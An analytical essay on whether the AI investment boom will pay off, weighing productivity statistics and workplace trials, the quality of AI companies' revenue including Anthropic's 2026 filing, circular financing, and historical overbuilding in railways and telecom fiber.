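National productivity is the hardest of the indicators to fake. A government agency calculates it from output and hours across the economy, so a technology company can't inflate it as it can its user counts. It also changes slowly, because a tool must make a large part of the workforce more productive before the average moves. Many things besides technology affect productivity, so people can easily credit a real rise to the wrong cause.

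### Electric motors and computers

The economist Paul David used factory electrification to show how long a new technology can be in use before it greatly raises output. A steam-powered factory had a central engine that drove its machines through heavy shafts and belts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how owners at first kept most of this equipment and added electric motors that each turned the shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when companies built new factories with a separate motor for each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

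For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, as electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Owners had waited to electrify partly because their old factories still worked and replacing them didn't pay. But electricity wasn't the only cause of the faster growth. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to save labour.

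Later research suggests that much of the delay was in getting electricity into factories. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and found that labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived and stayed higher. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron) found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive relative to those who did not. If this is right, anyone comparing individual factories could have seen the benefit well before it appeared in the national figures.

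Computers were similarly slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3% a year, and slowed again after about 2004.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that part of the delay in productivity gains is a measurement error. A company that adopts a major new technology has to retrain people and redesign how they work. Productivity statistics count the hours this takes but mostly leave out the value of the new methods.

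Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. In the second year, ten of them stop serving customers and reorganise the company's work around AI. The new methods are worth the $1 million of output the company gave up, and add $300,000 a year to sales from the third year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Output in the statistics | $10 million | $9 million | $10.3 million |
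| Value of the new methods built that year | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $103,000 |
| Output per worker including the new methods | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 14%. With the new methods included, productivity stays level and then rises by 3%. The statistics first understate growth and later overstate it, which gives the curve its J shape.

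For the whole economy, the paper works with total factor productivity, which is output relative to both capital and labour. Simplified to one technology, its formula for the error is

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment in the technology, and s is that measured investment as a share of output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that h is 3, s is 1%, investment is growing by 40% a year and the capital stock by 10%. The statistics then understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment starts growing more slowly than the capital stock, they overstate it instead. The J-curve can therefore explain missing productivity only while investment is growing faster than the capital stock.

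In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if hidden investment in computer hardware and software were counted. They infer this investment from how far companies' market values exceed their recorded assets. This is a problem in a boom, because a bubble in AI shares would look like a large stock of valuable new working methods.

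### Experiments with AI at work

Experiments compare similar people or tasks with and without AI, so they can give results sooner than national statistics. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

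*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies randomly chose which developers got an AI tool that suggested code. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Completed tasks are also an imperfect measure of output, since a developer can split the same work into more pieces.

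METR (2026) reports that its own trial in early 2025 found the opposite. Experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's design, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The result may differ from the larger trials because people who know a project that well have less to gain from a tool's suggestions. The developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

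METR began a second trial in August 2025, using better tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside ten of the original ones. This time AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

The second trial was hard to run because developers did not want to give up AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

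A trial can greatly understate the benefit of AI if developers withhold tasks where it helps. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 25 of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only 17%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. The refusals show that developers value AI, but developers in the first trial valued it even though it slowed them down. Together, the two trials make it likely that AI's effect on experienced developers improved during 2025, but they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

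### From faster tasks to company results

Faster work on one task may do little for a company's output. If programming takes up 30% of the work on a new product, halving the programming time saves 15% of the total work. But the product won't be released any sooner if everyone is waiting for a legal review.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may be no better at judging AI's effect on productivity than METR's developers were, and the survey predates most of the 2026 models. Still, the executives had little reason to play down a large gain, so their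 answers are decent evidence that few companies had one.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

A much bleaker figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report became famous after Estrada (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *MIT report* that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A pilot is a small trial a company runs before deciding whether to use a product widely.

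Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, found that the report's 95% included companies that had never run a pilot. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use successfully, so one in four pilots succeeded. The report itself made the same mistake in describing its results.

The standard for success was also high. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. The figure left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used them for work.

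Wiblin thinks the 5% came from 52 interviews, which would mean two or three companies succeeded. Three successes out of 52 are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 16%. The corrected figure is also uncertain, since three successes in about ten pilots are consistent with a true rate between 7% and 65%. Wiblin calls a 25% success rate impressive, but the sample is too small to establish that rate either.

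All four authors were working on AI agents, and their report recommended agent systems, including NANDA, as the remedy for the failures it described. Few people could check this when the story spread, because readers had to request the report through a form. Raynovich (2025) complained about the form and the report's reasoning that same month in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

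Companies said the main obstacle was an unwillingness to adopt new tools. According to Fortune (2025), the report attributed the problem more to organisations' inexperience with AI than to the quality of the models. These explanations fit a useful technology that companies have not yet learned to use, but Gill heard similar ones about abandoned expert systems, a technology that never spread.

### National productivity in 2026

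The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December it raised the estimate to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The annualised growth rate for the quarter is even less stable, and the same revision raised it from 3.6% to 4.9% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026).

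If people used AI in 10% of their working hours and produced 15% more in those hours, national productivity would be 1.5% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is not much more than the 0.3-point revision.

The size of any AI effect also depends on how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody knows. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew by an average of 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, and has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. AI could account for 0.9 points of the past year's 2.4% growth if the first rate is the baseline, but only 0.2 points if the second is. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT's release.

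The 2.4% rise could reflect a substantial AI effect or none, because other causes could also have raised or lowered the figure. Output rose quickly in the third quarter while hours worked did not grow. AI may have let companies produce more with the same staff, or they may have put off hiring for other reasons and worked their existing staff harder. Building data centers also adds to national output, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for them. Reorganising work around AI, however, may be holding measured productivity down, as the J-curve predicts.

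### Telling a delay from a failure

The lack of an early rise in national productivity is only weak evidence that a technology will never pay off. Computers had not produced such a rise by 1987 but did later, while expert systems produced none in the 1980s or afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 50% chance of paying off, and that the gain is still missing after four years in 95% of the booms that eventually pay off and 99% of those that never do. The missing gain would then lower the technology's chance of paying off only to 49%. But believers can't use Solow's 1987 remark that computers were missing from the productivity statistics as evidence for AI, because a missing gain is at least as common among failures.

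If a technology works, the companies that use it should pull ahead of similar companies that don't, years before the national average moves. This happened with computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Paradox Lost?* (1996) studied several hundred large American firms from 1987 to 1991, when national statistics showed little gain from computers, and found that firms with more computers produced substantially more.

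As early users reorganise their work, their lead over other companies should also grow, and similar leads should then appear in one industry after another. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing in the 1920s. If a technology fails, early users may report a few successes, but their lead stays small or disappears, and they gradually stop using it.

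Comparing companies that use a new technology with those that don't can overstate its effect, because well-managed companies tend to adopt new tools early and would probably pull ahead anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same company before and after adoption, or by comparing companies whose access to the technology depended on something unrelated to management, such as distance from a hydroelectric plant in the case of electricity.

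For AI, the first step is partly visible. Some workers produce more with AI in controlled trials, but most companies in the 2026 survey had not seen a gain. If AI is following the path of computers, companies that reorganised around it in 2024 and 2025 should have a measurable lead within a few years. If AI investment slowed, the J-curve would predict unusually fast growth in measured productivity. If productivity still did not pick up over the next several years, hidden investment could no longer explain the missing gain.

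## Revenue and where the money comes from

Businesses paid AI companies far more in 2026 than in 2025, although most firms in the 2026 survey of executives had seen no effect on their productivity. A customer who keeps paying presumably expects to get something for the money, so revenue is good evidence of demand. But in a boom, some of an industry's revenue is investors' money passing from one company to another. Four questions help to tell strong revenue from weak:

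- Is the buyer an end user or another company in the boom? A hospital pays for software with money it earned by treating patients. A start-up may be paying with its investors' money, and will have to stop when they do.
- Did the buyer earn the money, or borrow it from the seller?
- Does the buyer come back? One large order may be an experiment.
- Does the price cover the cost of serving the customer? Anyone can sell a lot of $10 notes for $9 each.

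The AI laboratories of the 1960s had almost no sales, but the other four booms all had plenty of revenue.

### Expert systems: big savings and small sales

DEC credited XCON with saving about $40 million a year, while the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and put their total savings at $10 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

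DEC's 59 maintenance staff would have cost less than $9 million a year even at $150,000 each, so XCON was almost certainly worth having. DuPont's systems saved an average of only $100,000 each, which would not have covered one employee at that rate. Systems like DuPont's were worthwhile only if they were very cheap to build and update. A company that bought expert systems because of XCON's results was therefore likely to be disappointed.

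These savings went to the users. Estimates of what the AI industry itself earned differ enormously. Russell and Norvig write that it grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Gill, who followed up the early expert systems, wrote that a market forecast at $4 billion turned out about ten times smaller. Cutter Information Corp. arrived at a smaller figure still. The three estimates count different things:

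| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Billions of dollars in 1988 (Russell and Norvig) | Expert systems, vision systems, robots, and specialised software and hardware |
| About $400 million (Gill) | Expert systems |
| $104.7 million in 1989 (Cutter Information Corp.) | American sellers of expert-system tools, including their consulting |

The narrowest figure leaves out hardware, finished applications and outside consulting. Sun, the workstation maker, said that about 5% of its revenue came from the AI market. Its sales were about $1.8 billion in its 1989 financial year, so that share would be about $90 million, nearly as much as all the tool sellers earned together. Including robots and vision systems could plausibly bring the total to billions. But many customers would have bought a workstation or a factory robot anyway, so the narrowest figure is a better guide to what they would pay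 for expert systems.

Unit sales were also a poor guide to income. The total number of VP-Expert copies sold doubled in 1989, but the combined income of companies selling small tools fell from $11 million to $6.5 million. VP-Expert cost $249, and shops often discounted it. By the newsletter's rough estimate, 37% of expert-system use was in government and defence, education, and corporate research, where a system doesn't have to pay for itself.

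Some analysts had noticed weak demand much earlier, and investors could have read about it in 1985. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a guide for corporate computer departments, said most of the excitement came from the media rather than users. It found few practical applications and warned of high maintenance costs.

### How a loan became a sale

Telecom equipment makers reported strong sales in the late 1990s, partly because they lent their customers the money to buy the equipment. This practice, called vendor financing, is ordinary when the borrower can repay, as with most car loans.

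Suppose an equipment maker lends a new phone company $100 million, and the phone company spends it on switches that cost $60 million to make. A year later the phone company goes bankrupt, and the equipment maker gets back $20 million of its loan.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Profit | +$40 million | −$80 million | −$40 million |
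| Cash | −$60 million | +$20 million | −$40 million |

In the first year the equipment maker reports a very profitable sale. But the $100 million the customer paid was money the company had lent it, so after spending $60 million on switches, the company is left with $60 million less cash. Investors can spot this by comparing profit with cash flow. A healthy business can also have less cash flow than profit while it grows, so the gap is a reason to look at the loans, not proof of trouble.

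Lucent, the largest American telecom equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing by late 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One customer, Winstar, had an agreement to borrow up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in April 2001. Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, also lent to its customers. Both companies' annual revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Bad loans were only part of the reason. Phone companies that had raised money from bondholders also stopped buying.

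Global Crossing, an owner of undersea cables that went bankrupt in January 2002, swapped capacity with other carriers. If two carriers each pay the other $50 million to use some of its fiber for 20 years, the payments cancel out. But a carrier that counts its sale immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over the 20 years adds $50 million of revenue in the first year and only $2.5 million of cost. Global Crossing published its own measure, "cash revenue", which counted such sales in full. Some swaps made sense, since a carrier with spare capacity across the Atlantic might need a route across the Pacific. But when both carriers had more fiber than they could use, neither had much reason to want the other's.

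### Who paid the dot-coms

Yahoo earned most of its money from advertising, and many of its advertisers were internet start-ups spending their investors' money. When investors stopped funding them, Yahoo's revenue fell from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. eBay charged fees to people who sold things on its website, and its revenue rose from $431 million to $749 million over the same year. Both websites worked and had millions of users, but Yahoo depended much more on customers who were part of the boom.

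Many lesser-known internet companies did better than the famous failures suggest. *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2007) studied companies that had sought venture capital for internet businesses and estimated that 48% survived for at least five years, a rate as good as or better than that in other new industries. Fewer than 15% had followed the fashionable strategy of growing as fast as possible and worrying about profit later.

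A small company that can't raise more money has to live on what its customers pay, so survival through the crash suggests that many of these companies had enough revenue to cover their costs. The sample came from companies that approached a single venture capital firm, so it might not be typical. Counting companies also gives a tiny survivor the same weight as a failure that lost hundreds of millions of dollars, so investors as a group could do very badly even with a survival rate of 48%.

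### Trading fees in cryptocurrency

Most income in cryptocurrency comes from trading. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, publishes audited accounts, and its trading fees have moved with the price of bitcoin:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of a bitcoin (approximate) | $47,000 | $28,000 | $29,000 | $66,000 |
| Coinbase's trading fees | $6.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
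| Coinbase's total revenue | $7.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.6 billion |

Falling prices reduce an exchange's revenue in two ways. The exchange usually charges a percentage of each trade, so it earns less on the same number of coins, and people trade less when prices stop rising. Protocols, which are programs that let people trade or lend on a blockchain without a company in between, have much the same problem, because trading protocols collect a fee on each trade and lending protocols lend mostly to traders.

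This revenue does well on most of the questions. The customers spend their own money, many of them come back, and the fees have covered Coinbase's costs in good years. But the customers are paying for a chance to profit from the boom itself, so the fees don't show how useful cryptocurrencies are outside speculation.

The main exception is interest on stablecoin reserves. Companies that issue stablecoins hold dollars in reserve, lend most of them to the US government, and keep the interest. Coinbase's share of this income was about $0.9 billion in 2024. The amount depends on interest rates and on how many stablecoins people hold, so Coinbase can earn it even when the price of bitcoin isn't rising.

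### Anthropic's accounts

Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to judge the leading AI developers' revenue mostly from announcements and leaks. Anthropic then had to publish its accounts to sell shares. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the growth rates, and the research firm Sacra compares revenue with spending on computing.

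| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on two items. It spent $5 billion on computers rented at short notice, which cost much more than those it books years ahead, and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. That charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but almost $22 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing such as convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and Anthropic had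 to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules.

The slowdown is harder to dismiss. Between the two quarters, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and spending on computing by about $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of computing came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Margins should recover when cheaper capacity arrives if short-term rentals caused most of the extra cost, but they may not if competition keeps pushing prices down.

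### What it costs to serve a customer

The margin on AI depends heavily on which computing costs you count. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of answering customers' requests at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in total in the same half, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of the difference was spent on developing new models.

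Anthropic can't reasonably leave out development costs, as a company with a finished product could, because its customers quickly move to newer models. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its costs would fall at once, but its sales would probably soon follow. The 55 cents is therefore closer to the real cost of staying in business, although some of that spending should bring in revenue for years.

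### Whether the customers come back

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had in 2025 were together paying about nine times as much in 2026, even after counting those who had left. If that ratio held for all its revenue, customers from a year earlier would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter. Curiosity is a poor explanation for an increase that large, though it could explain a first purchase.

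The average can be high even if many customers leave. If half left and the rest paid 18 times as much, the result would also be 900%. The figure also covers only one year, in which the models improved enormously, so it cannot show how customers behave when progress is slow.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. According to Kahn, in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter alone. This makes the figures easier to interpret, because customers who decide that AI isn't worth the money can stop paying almost immediately, and revenue would reflect that within months. However, Anthropic's own commitments to buy computing run for many years.

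Anthropic's 2025 revenue was also concentrated among a few customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of the year's sales of almost $4.6 billion. Some investors guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, tools that help people write software. If so, much of the money may have come originally from programmers and their employers, but some may have come from investors subsidising the tools. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, so losing one customer should matter less than it once did.

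### Run-rate revenue

AI companies often announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts Anthropic's announced run rate of $65 billion to sales of about $5.4 billion a month. An earlier run rate of $47 billion corresponded to $3.9 billion a month.

Run rates are useful when a company is growing quickly, because last year's total is out of date. But they are easy to misread as money already earned. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. A run rate also assumes that every month will be as good as the one the company picked. If a firm normally sells $100 million a month and gets one extra order for $50 million, its run rate rises from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, though the order adds only $50 million to the year's sales.

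OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from company statements. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion in 2024. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, including ordinary people and offices. If 100 million of them paid an average of $15 a month (an invented figure), subscriptions would bring in $18 billion a year. To work out OpenAI's profit, outsiders would need accounts as detailed as Anthropic's.

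### Circular deals

Many of the companies that sell computing to AI developers also invest in them or lend to them. This circular financing resembles what Lucent did. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals made since 2023. About $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt went into the deals, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

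The $1.4 trillion consists of promised future purchases, most of which are not yet anyone's revenue, so it does not show that $1.4 trillion of AI revenue is fake. The commitments also exceed the financing by $450 billion. In the phone company example, the loan paid for everything, but the AI firms would have to find nearly a third of the total elsewhere, from customers or new investors, even if they spent all the financing on the promised purchases.

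The greater danger is that several losses would arrive together. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" and that a handful of firms hold most of the financing and commitments. For example, a chip supplier might own $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, have lent it $20 billion, and expect $50 billion of orders from it. If the developer failed, the supplier would lose most of its investment, much of its loan and the orders in the same year, while a supplier with no shares in the developer or loans to it would lose only the orders.

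A supplier can take on some of this risk without lending, by guaranteeing a buyer's debt. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If the company can't pay, Broadcom will in effect have paid for some of its own products.

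Investments in AI developers can also raise a supplier's profits without any sale to a customer. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion because new investors had paid a higher price. A fall in the share price could reverse that gain.

Circular deals mostly inflate the suppliers' revenue. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays to use Amazon's computers, so some of Amazon's sales may depend on its own investment. Anthropic's sales to a bank or a software company don't depend on that investment. The IMF's figures are therefore a good reason to doubt that chip and cloud companies' revenue is secure, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people want to buy AI.

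### The sceptics' case and the reply

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, has made some of the most detailed arguments that AI is a bad business. He argues that developers spend more on computing than they earn, that run rates make their sales look better than they are, and that much of the money circulates among a few technology companies and the start-ups they supply. In October 2025 he reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud services alone in the first nine months of that year, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion.

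Anthropic's filing largely confirms this for 2025. Its revenue for those nine months works out at about $2.5 billion, and Sacra puts its total spending on computing at $4.4 billion. That is about 58 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, a worse ratio than Zitron's figures for Amazon suggested. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.77 for each dollar it spent on computing.

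Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, after using $2 billion in the same part of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A company that was just passing investors' money on to its suppliers would have much less left. However, operating cash flow leaves out what a company spends on building its own facilities, so it will make Anthropic's finances look better than they are as the company builds more of them.

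Sceptics can fairly answer that one company's good year doesn't show that the whole industry can do the same. Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter, rivals are cutting prices, and the company must grow a lot to pay for the computing it has ordered. Azhar, who is much more favourable, agrees that the filing doesn't show whether it can grow fast enough. Still, the claim that AI developers can't earn more than their computing costs, though reasonable on the evidence from 2025, is no longer true of Anthropic.

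### How much comes from outside the boom

Adding up the revenue of every AI company counts the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $58 of it on computing. If the cloud company that supplies the computing spends $30 on Nvidia's chips, the three companies report $188 of revenue between them, but only the law firm's $100 came from outside the group.

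No published figures show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI start-ups that depend on investors' money. A deliberately pessimistic guess is 40%, well above the 24% that its two largest customers provided in 2025. Even then, more than $10 billion in the third quarter would have come from other buyers, about seven times Anthropic's entire revenue a year before. Some of those buyers are technology companies whose own fortunes depend partly on AI, and they might spend less after a crash. Still, few plausible assumptions would make demand from outside the boom small. OpenAI's subscriptions are further evidence of that demand, since few people pay for ChatGPT with venture capital.

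Nvidia sells mainly to companies that are part of the AI boom. Two direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and most of its chips end up in AI data centers. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, nearly seven times Anthropic's. If OpenAI earned as much as Anthropic, the two together would have taken in about $34 billion in roughly the same period. The cloud companies have other AI customers and also use the chips in their own products, but they buy many of the chips with profits from advertising, shopping and older software, and increasingly with borrowed money. Those purchases depend on how much the buyers expect AI to earn later.

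## Capital spending and whether it pays back

Cloud companies order chips and start building data centers years before they know how much customers will pay to use them. Economists call this spending on long-lived assets capital expenditure. The companies can lose money even if many customers arrive, because they may have planned for many more.

### How a useful technology can ruin its builders

Suppose a telecom company expects traffic to grow eightfold a year, which means doubling every four months. It builds a network big enough for the traffic it expects in three years, or 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times today's. If traffic only doubles each year, the network will carry 8 times today's traffic after three years, and 98% of it will be idle even though demand grew very fast by ordinary standards.

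Much smaller errors can also be ruinous. A company that builds for 60% growth a year and gets 40% will be using only 59% of its capacity after four years. If it had hoped to earn $120 for every $100 of costs, it will earn about $70, because most of its costs stay the same when it has fewer customers than planned.

Prices usually fall as well. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more data through it costs almost nothing, so owners with idle capacity gain by accepting almost any price. When an owner can no longer repay its debts, somebody buys the network for a fraction of what it cost and keeps running it. Customers get cheap service, largely at the expense of the original investors.

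### British railways in the 1840s

The British railway mania is probably the best-documented case. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, reports that Parliament authorised 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Building took several years, so spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, which was 7.3% of British GDP and nearly as much as the national government's budget. Share prices had been falling since 1845, but companies kept building because they could earn nothing from a half-finished railway.

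In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) blames bad forecasts more than fraud for the losses. Promoters typically promised that a mile of line would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. The new lines cost 50% to 100% more than promised and brought in about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. Investors had expected yearly revenue of 10% of the building cost, before running expenses, and got between 2.5% and 5%.

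Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in the York & North Midland Railway, which had risen from £50 to £120, were down to £20.

Railway use still grew every year. The last column of this table, calculated from Odlyzko's figures, shows how much revenue the industry earned for every £100 that investors had put in.

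| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Revenue | Revenue per £100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £6.90 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4 million | £9.8 million | £4.80 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £5.20 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6 million | £20.5 million | £6.90 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | £7.60 |

Railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, even through the crash, but until 1848 investment rose faster. Some of the capital in 1848 was in lines that had not opened yet, so that year looks a little worse than it was. It took ten years for £100 of capital to again earn as much as it had in 1845. An investor who looked only at usage would have correctly judged the railways to be a real and lasting technology, but could still have lost most of their money.

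Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the losses, because there were reliable measures of how much transport people would pay for. But *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, that was also huge and wildly speculative and turned out to be profitable for investors. People who had heard sceptics' warnings in the 1830s and then watched the railways succeed had a reason to ignore the same warnings ten years later.

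### The fiber glut of 2001

The telecom companies of the late 1990s planned for something close to the eightfold example, partly because of WorldCom's false figure for traffic growth. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fiber networks in the United States cost around $100 billion. Hecht reports in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that a speaker at an industry meeting in March 2001 estimated that lenders had made some $250 billion in dubious loans for laying fiber.

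Better equipment made the glut worse. In the mid-1990s a strand of fiber on the busiest routes carried 2.5 billion bits per second. By 1998 engineers could send many colors of light down the same strand, and Lucent promised equipment that would carry 10 billion bits per second on each of 40 colors. That is 160 times as much, enough for seven years of growth if traffic doubled every year, without digging new trenches.

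Estimates that about 95% of the fiber lay unused, like the one in The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), exaggerate the waste. Digging is expensive and extra strands are cheap, so a sensible company lays many more than it needs at first. The surplus was still large by a fairer measure. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* gives an estimate that traffic was using 5% to 15% of the internet backbone capacity that already had equipment attached.

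*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* found excess only in the routes that companies leased or swapped, not in those they owned. This is evidence against the view that companies built too much. But the study counted miles of route, and a route can be worth building and still have far more capacity than anyone needs.

Prices collapsed, as the telecom example would predict. Light Reading, a telecom news site, reported that the cost of leasing capacity on long-distance routes had fallen by an average of 70% in two years. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, cites an OECD estimate that foreign buyers paid $4 billion between 2000 and 2004 for international networks worth over $30 billion. Buyers who pay 13 cents on the dollar have much less investment to recover, so they can make money at prices that bankrupted the builders.

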